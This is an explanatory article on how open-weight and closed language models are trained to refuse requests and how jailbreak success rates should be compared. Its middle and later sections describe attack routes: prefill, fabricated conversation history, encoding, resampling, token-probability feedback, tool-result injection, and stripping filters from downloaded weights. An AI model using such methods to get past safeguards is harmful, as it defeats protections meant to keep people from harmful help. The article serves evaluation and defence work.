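# Open-weight and closed instruction-tuned language models: alignment methods, attack surface and the choice of targets for jailbreak evaluation

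## What is compared: a set of weights or a complete service

An instruction-tuned language model is a text-generating program that its developer has trained to follow requests and to refuse some of them. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. The two main kinds are open-weight models, which developers publish as files that anyone can download and run, and closed models, which developers keep to themselves and sell access to over the internet. Researchers attack both kinds to find out how easily a person could get forbidden help from them, and publish the results as success rates. Readers compare these rates to judge whether open or closed models are safer. These comparisons are difficult because a downloaded file and a commercial service are different things, even though people call both "the model".

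### From predicting text to refusing requests

Training begins with pretraining. The developer takes a neural network, which is a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights or parameters, and runs it over an enormous collection of documents. At each step the network predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the training program adjusts the weights to make the correct token more likely. Given some text, the trained model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which documents two open-weight models, reports a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens, trillions of tokens of training text and 2.1 million hours of computing on high-end graphics processors for the larger model.

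A pretrained model continues text, and that is not yet the same as helping. Given a question, it may well produce three more questions, since lists of questions are common in documents. Instruction tuning, part of what developers call post-training, turns it into an assistant by training it further on requests and suitable responses. It also teaches the model a chat format. In the gpt-oss format, special markers separate the messages and each message carries a role. Where instructions conflict, a system message outranks the developer's message, and the developer's outranks the user's. In the same phase OpenAI taught the models to reason at length, to use tools and to refuse requests such as those for illicit advice. (The training algorithms have a section of their own.)

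A model generates a refusal the same way as any other output. Training makes refusals more probable after certain requests, but the weights contain no separate mechanism that blocks answers. A tester can therefore learn little from a refusal about what information the model could provide. Models sometimes refuse harmless requests too, which developers call over-refusal. In the extreme case, a model that refused every request would resist every attack but be useless.

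### Open-weight, open-source and closed

"Open" has several meanings. The *International AI Safety Report 2025*, an assessment by a multinational group of experts, calls a model open-weight if its weights are freely available for download. This meaning matters most for security because anyone who has the weights can run the model, inspect its internal computations and alter it.

"Open-source" is a stricter label than "open-weight". The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open-source software, also defines open-source AI. Under its definition, users must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The developer must therefore release the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer may withhold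 data that it cannot share if it describes that data fully.

Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026), in *Can Open Be Too Open?*, find the Initiative's standard too loose on data. They reserve "fully transparent" for models, such as OLMo and Pythia, whose developers publish the weights, the training pipeline and all or most of the data. Llama 4, Qwen 3 and Mistral Large 3 are open-weight only, and GPT-5, Claude Opus and Gemini 3 are fully closed. Although the gpt-oss models carry Apache 2.0, a standard open-source software licence, they are open-weight and not open-source by the Initiative's standard, because OpenAI describes their training data in a few sentences.

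### What a service adds to the weights

Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, define a closed model as a system that accepts text, processes it by a hidden procedure and emits text. One or more language models do part of the processing, but the provider may also add a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's message), filters, web search, stored information about the user, hidden reasoning and an undisclosed rule for choosing tokens. An outsider who sees a refusal cannot tell which component produced it. Michaelov and colleagues call this the credit assignment problem.

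Comparing services also raises a versioning problem, because a provider can change any component, or the weights, without changing the product's name. In 2023, researchers tested the March and June releases of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on recognising prime numbers, and performance shifted by as much as 60% between releases of the same model. Both GPT-3.5 versions have since gone offline, so nobody can rerun the comparison.

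Safeguards can also belong to either the weights or the service. A model-level safeguard, such as a learned refusal, is trained into the weights and is copied with them. A system-level safeguard, such as a classifier that screens inputs or outputs, a monitor or an account ban, sits outside the weights. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), points out that monitoring, classifiers and bans require control over access, so no developer can impose them on every copy of a public model. A developer can publish a filter alongside the weights, but anyone running the model can trivially switch it off (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*). Learned refusals remain after download until somebody changes the weights. For this reason, the *International AI Safety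 Report 2026* (2026) judges that safeguards are much easier to remove from open-weight models, even though developers train both open and closed models to refuse.

OpenAI called its gpt-oss document a "model card" rather than a "system card" because other people will build the systems that use the models. Some of them will need to add their own safeguards to match the protections in OpenAI's products.

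Two products built on the same weights can differ in test results as much as two different models. The clearest example comes from Anthropic, a closed developer, which released one set of weights as two products in June 2026. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes them as two configurations of the same model. Fable 5 went on general release with classifiers that screen for cybersecurity and biology, among other subjects. Mythos 5 went to a small number of vetted partners with the relevant safeguards lifted. On tests of skills such as writing software exploits, Mythos 5 scored far ahead of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5 scored about the same as Opus 4.8, because its classifiers caught the requests and passed them to Opus 4.8. The current versions keep this arrangement, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*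 (2026).

Even the system prompt can affect safety. Anthropic's testing found that some of the June model's responses to users discussing suicide and self-harm had become worse. The company largely addressed this by updating the system prompt on claude.ai while it worked on a fix in training. People using the same weights without that prompt would not have benefited from the update.

### One question, two routes

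Take a harmless question: why does vinegar remove limescale from a kettle?

Suppose first that a tester has downloaded gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, which runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory. The tester's own software puts the question in the chat format, adds any system message the tester has written, and splits the text into tokens. It runs these through the weights to get probabilities for the next token, picks one by a rule the tester has set, and repeats the process until the model produces an end marker. Nobody else has seen the question, and no filter has screened it. If the model had refused, the cause would be in the weights or in settings the tester controls. The file will be the same next year, although Michaelov and colleagues warn that different hardware, software or numerical precision can still shift the output.

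Now the tester signs in to Anthropic's web application and puts the question to Fable 5 as it stood at launch. Anthropic's system prompt precedes the question, and classifiers, which Anthropic describes as separate AI systems that can stop the main model from responding, check the request. The classifiers look for chemistry, among other subjects, and the kettle question involves some chemistry. Anthropic acknowledged at launch that it had tuned them cautiously enough to catch some benign requests. Fable 5 will most likely answer, since more than 95% of sessions in the company's early data involved no intervention. If a classifier does fire, Opus 4.8 writes the answer and a notice informs the user. If a classifier fires on a question sent through the API (the interface by which other programs call the model), the default is to block the request and return a category of reason instead of an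 answer. Anthropic keeps the traffic for 30 days in all these cases.

A harmless question sent to "Fable 5" can produce an answer from Fable 5, an answer from a different model, or a block. A tester who records the block as a refusal wrongly attributes a classifier's decision to the model's weights.

Anthropic at least announces the switch. In general, as Zingg and colleagues point out, users of a closed model have to trust that the service is running the model it advertises, and they can check only by studying its behaviour. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can compare the file's digital fingerprint with the published one. A tester who reaches an open-weight model through a hosting company loses that advantage and is in effect testing a service, because the host's endpoint (the service that receives the queries) may have its own system prompt, settings and filters.

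Whether a tester should attack a set of weights or a complete service depends on the claim being tested. Michaelov and colleagues argue that a closed service cannot support reliable conclusions about why its language model behaves as it does, and that even a comparison between whole products needs stable versions, which to their knowledge no provider guarantees. That seems right for claims about training. For questions about misuse, though, it is fair to compare the full service with the bare weights, because an attacker has to get past a closed service's filters but can delete those on a downloaded model. That comparison doesn't show whose refusal training is better.

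### Jailbreaks, judges and attack success rates

A jailbreak is an input or manipulation that makes a model comply with a request its safeguards should stop. A universal jailbreak is a single reusable jailbreak that works on most harmful requests in a domain, though the threshold for "most" varies by study. Red teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses, and the target is the model or system under attack.

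Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, put this into notation. A target L receives a prompt P and returns a response R = L(P; φ). The symbol φ stands for the configuration: the system prompt, the degree of randomness in choosing tokens, the maximum length of the answer and so on. Writing φ into the definition is useful because it makes the settings part of what the tester attacked. A judge J, which may be a person, a simple rule or another language model, then compares the response with the original harmful request and returns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. With one attempt at each of n requests, the attack success rate (ASR) is the average of those verdicts:

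$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(R_i; P_i)$$

Suppose a tester applies the same jailbreak once to each of 100 harmful requests and sends them all to one target. If the judge marks 12 of the responses as successes, the attack success rate (ASR) is 12%. That figure is specific to the attack, the 100 requests, the target in the configuration tested, and the judge.

The choice of judge alone can greatly change the attack success rate (ASR). *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports an experiment with a minimal attack, in which the researchers sent a model unchanged harmful requests several times. The ASR was 100% when the judge only searched for refusal phrases, a method that counts any answer without them as a success, even a rambling or useless one. The ASR was 50% when a language model, Qwen3, assessed the content of the answers, and the researchers' own informal reading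 suggested 42%.

### Five attributes of a target

A model's size is its number of parameters. The larger gpt-oss model has 116.8 billion, of which 5.1 billion are active for any one token, and the smaller has 20.9 billion. Testers need to know the size because it determines what hardware the experiment requires, and because a difference between a small open model and a large closed one may be due more to size than to openness.

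Release date matters for a similar reason. AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, performed about as well on short cybersecurity tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it matched a closed model almost seven months older. If a tester compares an open model from last year with a closed model from this month, the difference in results will partly reflect a year of progress in model development.

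The licence sets the legal terms on which others may use the model. It does not change the model's behaviour, but it affects whether a tester may modify the weights or publish an altered copy. For a closed model, the provider's terms of service take its place.

Access is what the tester can see and change. White-box access includes the weights and internal computations, while black-box access covers only inputs and outputs. Access determines the attack surface, which is everything an attacker can observe or change to obtain a forbidden output. Casper and colleagues describe this surface as larger for open-weight models. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) notes that many attacks through the input work on both open-weight and closed models, whereas some need the weights. A tester therefore has to say whether two targets faced the same attacks. Access to one model can also help an attacker against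 another. In a transfer attack, the attacker develops a jailbreak on a model that is open to inspection and then tries it on a closed one.

The alignment pipeline is the series of data choices and training stages the developer used to shape what the model will and will not do. Of the five, it affects refusals most directly, so a tester who wants to explain an ASR rather than just report it needs to know something about the pipeline. Developers often disclose little about it. Casper and colleagues complain that model cards commonly omit even how much data the developer filtered.

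## How the two kinds of model are trained to refuse

Open-weight and closed developers use the same few techniques: supervised fine-tuning on example answers, training on comparisons between answers, reinforcement learning with automatic graders, and training on a written statement of how the model should behave. The published record on algorithms therefore gives little support to the common explanation that models differ in robustness because closed developers use different alignment methods. Much less is public about how much work each developer puts into refusals.

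### Supervised fine-tuning

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer collects requests with good answers and trains the model to reproduce the answers. For a request $x$ and an example answer $y$ made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before position $t$, and $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ for the probability that the model assigns to the next token of the example. The loss falls as the example answer becomes more likely. To teach refusal, developers include harmful requests paired with refusals. They also include harmless requests that sound alarming, paired with helpful answers, because otherwise the model may learn to refuse any request that contains an alarming word.

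Safety examples can be a tiny part of the SFT data. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an unusually full breakdown of this data for Beam, an open-weight model from the company Reflection. Reflection trained one version of the model for coding and similar work and another for behaviour, then merged them. In the SFT data for the behaviour version, which Reflection calls the alignment teacher, safety data made up 1.62% of the examples and 0.18% of the tokens. To build this safety set, Reflection repeatedly trained a model, searched for prompts that made it comply with harmful requests or refuse harmless ones, and added those prompts to the data for the next round.

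### Learning from comparisons

An SFT example gives the model one answer to copy and no information about how much worse another answer would be. Preference optimisation supplies that information. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used in 2022 to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, people compare pairs of answers to the same request. The developer then trains a reward model $r_\phi$, a second network with weights $\phi$ that gives each answer a score, so that the scores predict the choices:

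$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The preferred answer is $y_w$ and the rejected one is $y_l$. If the reward model scores a refusal at 2 and a harmful answer at 0, it predicts that a rater will prefer the refusal with probability $\sigma(2) \approx 0.88$.

The developer then trains the language model to earn high scores:

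$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

$\mathcal{D}$ is the set of training requests, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average, which in the first term is taken over requests and the model's own answers to them. $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model, usually the one that SFT produced. $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from that copy's, and $\beta$ sets how heavily the objective penalises that movement. Without the penalty, the model could drift towards strange text that the reward model wrongly scores highly.

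Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the reward model. The best possible solution to the RLHF objective has a known form, $\pi^*(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta} / Z(x)$, where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. The last term is the same for both answers to a request, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Putting the difference into the formula for the rater's choice yields the loss of direct preference optimisation (DPO):

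$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

In an example pair, the request is harmful, $y_w$ is a refusal and $y_l$ is a compliant answer. The probabilities used here are made up and far larger than real ones for whole answers. The frozen copy gives the refusal a probability of 0.10 and the compliant answer 0.40. Before training, the model gives the same probabilities as its copy, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is $-\log 0.5 \approx 0.693$. After some training, the probability of the refusal has risen to 0.30 and that of the compliant answer has fallen to 0.20. With $\beta = 0.1$, the term in brackets is $0.1 \times (\log 3 - \log 0.5) \approx 0.179$, and the loss has dropped to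 about 0.608.

DPO's loss can improve even when the refusal becomes less likely, which is a weakness of the method. If the refusal's probability had instead fallen from 0.10 to 0.05 and the compliant answer's from 0.40 to 0.04, the loss would still have improved, to about 0.616. DPO rewards making the refusal more likely relative to the compliant answer, and the probability lost by both can go to other answers that appear in no pair.

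### Reinforcement learning with graders

Human comparisons are expensive, so developers have largely moved to automatic graders. DeepSeek, the Chinese developer of the open-weight V4 models, has dropped the conventional reward model, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). For tasks that no simple rule can check, its engineers write scoring guides and have the language model itself grade answers against them. They train the model to grade and to answer together, so they need only a small set of human annotations.

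DeepSeek's training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has spread well beyond the company, and Reflection used it for Beam. For each request the model writes a group of answers, and the grader gives each answer $i$ a reward $r_i$. The algorithm then computes an advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

and makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Suppose that a harmful request draws three refusals, each worth 1, and one compliant answer worth 0. The refusals get an advantage of about +0.58 and the compliant answer gets −1.73. If all four answers are refusals, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the request. Reflection accordingly removed the safety tasks that its model already handled reliably after SFT.

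For refusals, the grader's instructions matter at least as much as the algorithm. Reflection's judge passes a response that refuses a harmful request or redirects the user to something safer, and fails the same behaviour when the request is harmless. Unlike a simple judge, it is also given the original harmful request when the training prompt is a jailbreak, which helps with attacks that encode the request or place it among innocent questions. The mixture held five harmful tasks for every harmless one, and safety tasks had a fixed 5% weight in the reinforcement learning of the alignment teacher.

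The *Beam Model Technical Report* also offers a formula for how such training spreads a behaviour. If a fraction $p$ of the model's answers show the behaviour, its log-odds $L = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$ change at roughly the rate

$$\frac{dL}{dt} \approx 2\kappa\eta\, g\, p(1-p)$$

where $g$ is the behaviour's reward advantage over the alternatives, in standard deviations, and $\kappa\eta$ is a constant of the training recipe. At $p = 0.01$ the factor $p(1-p)$ is about 0.01, and at $p = 0.5$ it is 0.25, so the behaviour spreads some 25 times faster once half the answers show it. Reinforcement learning can therefore do little with a refusal that the model almost never produces. Reflection planted each desired behaviour with a few SFT examples first. A companion formula for the reward itself predicted the gains in 318 training runs with a correlation of 0.79.

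Some pipelines have one more stage, and it can undo part of the safety work. DeepSeek trained more than ten specialist models and merged them by on-policy distillation: the student model writes answers, and training moves its token probabilities towards those of the specialists. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{OPD}}(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{E_i}\big)$$

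with $N$ specialists $\pi_{E_i}$ and a weight $w_i$ for each. Reflection merged its two teachers the same way and measured what happened to refusals. During the alignment teacher's reinforcement learning, correct refusal of harmful requests rose by 8.3% in relative terms and compliance with harmless ones fell by 10.5%. During the merger, harmful refusal fell by 4.4% and harmless compliance recovered by 9.9%. If each change is relative to the stage before, the two stages together raised refusal of harmful requests by about 3.5% and lowered compliance with harmless ones by under 2%. The released model refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests on Reflection's own test and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones. A description of a model's safety stage is thus an incomplete guide to its refusals, because later stages can shift them.

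### Training on a written specification

Several developers write down the standard they use for grading answers and producing example answers. Anthropic introduced the idea in 2022 with Constitutional AI. A model drafts an answer, criticises the draft against a list of written principles and revises it, and the developer fine-tunes on the revisions. A model then compares pairs of answers by the same principles, and its choices replace the human choices in RLHF. Anthropic published a much longer constitution for Claude in January 2026. The company says that it uses the text at several stages of training, and that Claude generates training data from it, including rankings of possible answers.

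OpenAI has published its equivalent, the Model Spec, since 2024, when *Introducing the Model Spec* presented a first draft. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) reorganises the document around five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent. Another, harm minimisation, covers respecting firm safety boundaries and considering the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new text with the old and judged them similar in philosophy and in practice. His main new criticism is that several principles would settle many of the examples equally well, so neither a model nor a reader can learn from them what to do in a difficult case.

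OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) distinguishes hard rules, which neither users nor developers can override, from defaults, which they can. The model should refuse to help build a bomb no matter who asks. If a user asks for a comic insult, the model should generally provide one, because the request outranks the default that discourages abuse. A tester who scores that insult as a successful jailbreak is therefore counting intended behaviour as a failure.

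OpenAI calls the Spec "an interface, not an implementation", writes it mainly for human readers, and says that no single method teaches everything in it. The method OpenAI has described in most detail is deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about safety rules before it answers. In Reflection's adaptation for Beam, a model receives the written safety policy along with a request and produces several candidate answers, each with its reasoning. A judge discards candidates that comply with a harmful request or refuse a harmless one. A separate model rewrites the surviving reasoning so that it reads as thinking about principles rather than reciting a policy. Reflection then fine-tunes on the results with the policy removed from the prompt, so the model has to supply the principles itself.

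Neither company's models behave exactly as its document describes. OpenAI lists several reasons for the gap. Training can lag behind the text, which usually describes behaviour up to three months ahead. Training can also accidentally teach something inconsistent with the text, and it cannot cover every situation. A model can give the right outputs in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently elsewhere. OpenAI says deliberative alignment helps with this last problem but does not solve it. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, relaying Reuters, reported in *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026) that when the October version appeared, OpenAI again acknowledged that its current models did not fully meet the Spec and said it was exploring new training methods.

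### What open-weight developers disclose

Open-weight developers differ widely in what they publish about refusals. *DeepSeek-V4* gives the learning rate, the weighting of minor terms in the loss and the design of the servers that ran the training. Its account of post-training covers reasoning, tool use and the merging of specialist models, but does not describe how the models learned to refuse. DeepSeek may well have trained refusals, but readers cannot tell what method or how much data it used.

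Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, has disclosed a little more. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a trillion-parameter model whose post-training combined synthetic data on tool use with reinforcement learning. For safety, the developers automated the search for difficult prompts. According to a published summary of the paper, an attack model writes prompts, a target model answers them, and a judge model uses a task-specific scoring guide to label each exchange a success or a failure. This resembles Reflection's cycle of attacking and retraining.

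*Kimi K3* (2026) introduced a model of 2.8 trillion parameters, and K3.1 Pro followed within months. Kimi describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with substantially more post-training compute, including joint reinforcement learning across hundreds of domains, and describes the benefits as gains in capability. Given how much refusals changed between stages of Beam's training, a jailbreak result for K3 should not be assumed to hold for K3.1 Pro without a new test.

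According to the gpt-oss model card, OpenAI used deliberative alignment to teach the two models to refuse, to resist jailbreaks and to follow the instruction hierarchy. The card does not give the number of safety examples.

The OLMo models, from the US non-profit Allen Institute for AI, are fully transparent. The institute post-trained OLMo 2 with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. In the published SFT mixture, roughly 111,000 of some 939,000 examples come from three datasets about refusal, jailbreaks and harmless requests that look harmful. That is close to 12%, about seven times Beam's share. This share is a weak measure of safety effort, because Beam's alignment teacher also had a safety component in its reinforcement learning, Reflection selected its examples by attacking the model, and a few hard examples may teach more than many easy ones. With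 OLMo 2, however, outsiders can read the examples and debate their quality.

### Whether closed models use different methods

The claim that closed models have different alignment methods can mean that their developers use different algorithms, put more effort into safety data, or simply disclose different things.

On the public evidence, it is wrong to say that closed models are known to use different alignment algorithms from open-weight models. The best evidence comes from OpenAI, which develops both kinds and used deliberative alignment for its closed reasoning models and then for the open-weight gpt-oss. Reflection, which releases weights, adopted the same published technique. Ideas have also moved the other way, since DPO came from academics and GRPO from an open-weight developer. The methods Anthropic has disclosed also look familiar. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 names RLHF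 and reinforcement learning from AI feedback. A closed developer could still have an important technique that it has never described, but this can't be tested from outside.

The effort a developer puts into safety training is a more promising explanation than the algorithm for differences in refusal. Two developers could both report SFT followed by GRPO, while one spent months attacking its own model and the other added a small public dataset at the end. I would expect their models to refuse very differently despite the shared algorithms. Anthropic and OpenAI have strong commercial reasons to invest in safety training, and probably invest more than most open-weight developers, but this is an inference because neither publishes the size of its safety data. Open-weight developers also differ from one another, which is a reason not to treat them as one group.

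Open-weight and closed developers differ in what they disclose. Closed developers publish long accounts of how a model should behave but little about how they trained it. *DeepSeek-V4* describes loss functions and hardware in detail but doesn't specify which requests the model should refuse. A tester can therefore judge a closed OpenAI model against its developer's own standard but can't explain the result. With a DeepSeek model, the tester may know a lot about the training without knowing which answers count as failures.

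| What an outsider wants to know | Public weights, data and code (OLMo 2) | Public weights only (Beam, gpt-oss, DeepSeek V4) | Closed (Claude, GPT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which algorithms trained the refusals | Can read the code and rerun it | Depends on the developer's account | Depends on the developer's account |
| How much safety data there was | Can count and read the examples | Depends on the developer's account, where there is one | No published figure to check |
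| How the model behaves | Can test the weights directly | Can test the weights directly | Can test only the service |

Releasing weights lets outsiders examine the result of the training in great detail, but it doesn't tell them what the training was. They still have to take Reflection's percentages on trust, as they do Anthropic's statements.

### Why refusals can be shallow

Both kinds of model may share a weakness that comes from generating text one token at a time. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) measured how far the token probabilities of a tuned Llama 2 model diverged from those of its pretrained version at each position in harmful answers. The divergence was large over the first few tokens and small afterwards. A pretrained model with no safety training also usually refused when made to begin its answer with a typical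 refusal phrase. Much of the tuned model's safety therefore came from how it began its answers.

An example shows why ordinary testing misses this. Suppose a pretrained model opens with a refusal 10% of the time, and tuning raises the figure to 98% but leaves all later probabilities unchanged. The tuned model will refuse 98 of 100 harmful requests. In the other two cases, or whenever an attacker gets a compliant opening in place, it will continue as the pretrained model would have. Placing such an opening directly is called prefilling.

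The training objectives suggest why refusal training mainly affects the start of an answer. In SFT, the example answer to a harmful request refuses from its first word. Every later term in the loss is conditioned on the beginning of a refusal, so the model isn't trained on what to do halfway through a harmful answer. Preference pairs usually contrast a complete refusal with a complete compliant answer, and changing the opening is the easiest way to widen the gap between their probabilities. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own answers. Once it reliably opens with a refusal, it stops producing harmful beginnings to learn from, and under GRPO a group of answers with identical rewards provides no training signal.

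Qi and colleagues' remedy was to put the missing situations into the data. They fine-tuned on answers that begin harmfully and then break off into a refusal. With $h_{\le k}$ for the first $k$ tokens of a harmful answer and $r_1, \dots, r_T$ for the refusal that follows, the loss on such an example is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(r_t \mid x, h_{\le k}, r_{<t})$$

and $k$ varies between examples, so that the model practises stopping at different depths. The tuned model became much harder to break with prefilled openings.

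Reflection used a related method to train Beam. In some training conversations, the assistant has already given harmful content in earlier turns, and the model learns to refuse in the last one. Reflection mentions prefilling as a case where this should help. The training doesn't fully match prefilling, because the model practises recovering at the start of a new turn, where a refusal would naturally go, whereas after a prefill it has to recover in the middle of an answer.

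A model trained with deliberative alignment reasons before it answers, so it has many tokens in which to recognise a harmful request. This should make its decision whether to refuse depend less on the opening phrase of the answer. But it may just move the weak point to the first words of the reasoning, which anyone running an open-weight model can write as easily as the first words of the answer.

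Other proposals work on the network's internal computations or on earlier training. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, trained models so that the internal activity that accompanies harmful text gets diverted, whichever word the answer has reached. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports better results from adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AI before post-training begins, at a marginal cost in general ability, and presents this as a complement to post-training. (Removing dangerous material from the pretraining data is a different measure, aimed at what the model knows.)

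Training of this kind is already one of the most common defences in the research literature. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) attributes its popularity to its durability and to the low overhead it adds to each request once the resistance is in the weights. However, a developer must repeat the work for every model. The paper's comparison of attacks excludes prefilling and fine-tuning by the attacker, so a model could do well in it and still have shallow refusals.

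## What a closed model's API exposes and what screens its traffic

If a model's refusals depend on the first few words of its answer, an attacker who can write those words has a way to bypass the refusals. The provider of a closed model decides whether users can write them, because every request reaches the weights through an API whose fields the provider designed. The provider can also screen the request on arrival, monitor the model as it generates the answer, and check the answer before the user sees it. The fields and the screening both change from month to month, sometimes while the weights stay the same.

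### What a request can contain

An API gives a programmer far more control than a chat application, where users control little beyond their own messages and attachments. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) lists the layers of a request that an attacker can manipulate: the system prompt, the conversation history, the user's message, the tool definitions and results, and any follow-up messages. Some providers also let the caller set the randomness of the output, see token probabilities, prefill the answer or fine-tune the model.

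| Input or feature | What an attacker can try with it |
|---|---|
| System prompt | Assign a persona or standing rules in a place the model has learned to trust more than user text |
| Conversation history | Invent earlier turns in which the assistant appears to have complied |
| User text | Disguise the request as fiction, code or official policy, encode it, or spread it over several turns |
| Images | Put the words in a picture, where a text filter may not read them |
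| Tool definitions and results | Place instructions in material that models sometimes treat as more authoritative than user text |
| Sampling settings | Raise the randomness and resample until one answer complies |
| Token probabilities | Measure whether a small edit made a compliant answer more likely |
| Prefill | Write the opening of the answer, where most refusals happen |
| Fine-tuning | Retrain the weights on the provider's own machines |

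An attacker can make up earlier turns of a conversation because the caller usually resends the whole conversation with each request, and the server responds to whatever it receives.

Attackers can also combine techniques. Timm and colleagues assembled 67 building blocks, mostly from public sources, and counted over 100 million valid combinations even when they allowed only one encoding at a time. Most published attacks need only a customer's access. Of the 34 methods that Xu and colleagues tabulate, six require the weights. The other 28 need only query access to the target model, though three of them also use a second model that the attacker controls.

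Token probabilities help an attacker, who learns very little from a refusal alone. If an edit to the prompt raises the probability of a compliant opening from 0.1% to 0.3%, the model will almost certainly still refuse, but an attacker who can see the probabilities knows that the edit helped and can build on it. Xu and colleagues credit this kind of feedback for the efficiency of a family of attacks.

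Because sampling is random, an attacker who repeats a refused request may get a different response. If a model complies with a request 1% of the time, the probability that it complies at least once in 100 independent tries is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. When the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a cybersecurity task, AISI got past the refusal by repeating the task a few times. Anthropic's API rejects non-default sampling settings on several recent models, including Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5. Callers therefore cannot increase the randomness, but they can still repeat a request.

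### The withdrawal of prefill

Prefill is the clearest case of an API change that altered the attack surface. In 2025, Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended that developers write the first words of Claude's answer to skip preambles, force a format such as JSON, or keep a character consistent in role play. An attacker can use the same feature to supply a compliant opening, which is the situation that shallow refusal training handles worst.

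Anthropic dropped prefill with Claude Opus 4.6. The 5 February 2026 entry in Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* announces the change in one sentence and gives no reason, so a security motive is only a plausible guess. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 also return an error if a request contains a prefill. Developers who used prefill to get JSON can use structured outputs instead.

Removing the prefill field doesn't make a model's refusals less dependent on the opening words of its response. If Opus 4.6's refusals still depend on them, the weakness remains, but API customers have no way to reach it. This complicates comparisons over time. If a prefill attack often succeeds on an older Claude model and always fails on Opus 4.6, the missing field could account for the whole difference.

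According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, developers can also no longer turn off the model's reasoning or force it to call a tool. A forced tool call dictates how an answer starts, much as prefill does, so removing the option closes a similar route for attackers. The API now also checks whether a caller who sends back the model's encrypted reasoning has changed earlier parts of the conversation, and by default it returns an error to newer accounts that have. Anthropic links this check to illicit distillation, in which a competitor trains a model on Claude's outputs. An attacker can still invent a conversation history, but can't easily pair it with reasoning that Claude produced in a different conversation.

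Since May 2026, API callers of Opus 4.8 have been able to insert system messages partway through a conversation, which gives them a second place to put text that the model treats as authoritative.

### The filters a request meets

The first obstacle to a harmful request in a form the API accepts is usually an input classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic trains such filters. The developer writes a "constitution" that defines permitted and forbidden content, has a language model generate examples of both, and trains classifiers on the examples. When the rules change, the developer can generate new data and retrain. The system in the paper paired an input classifier with an output classifier that judged the answer as the model generated it.

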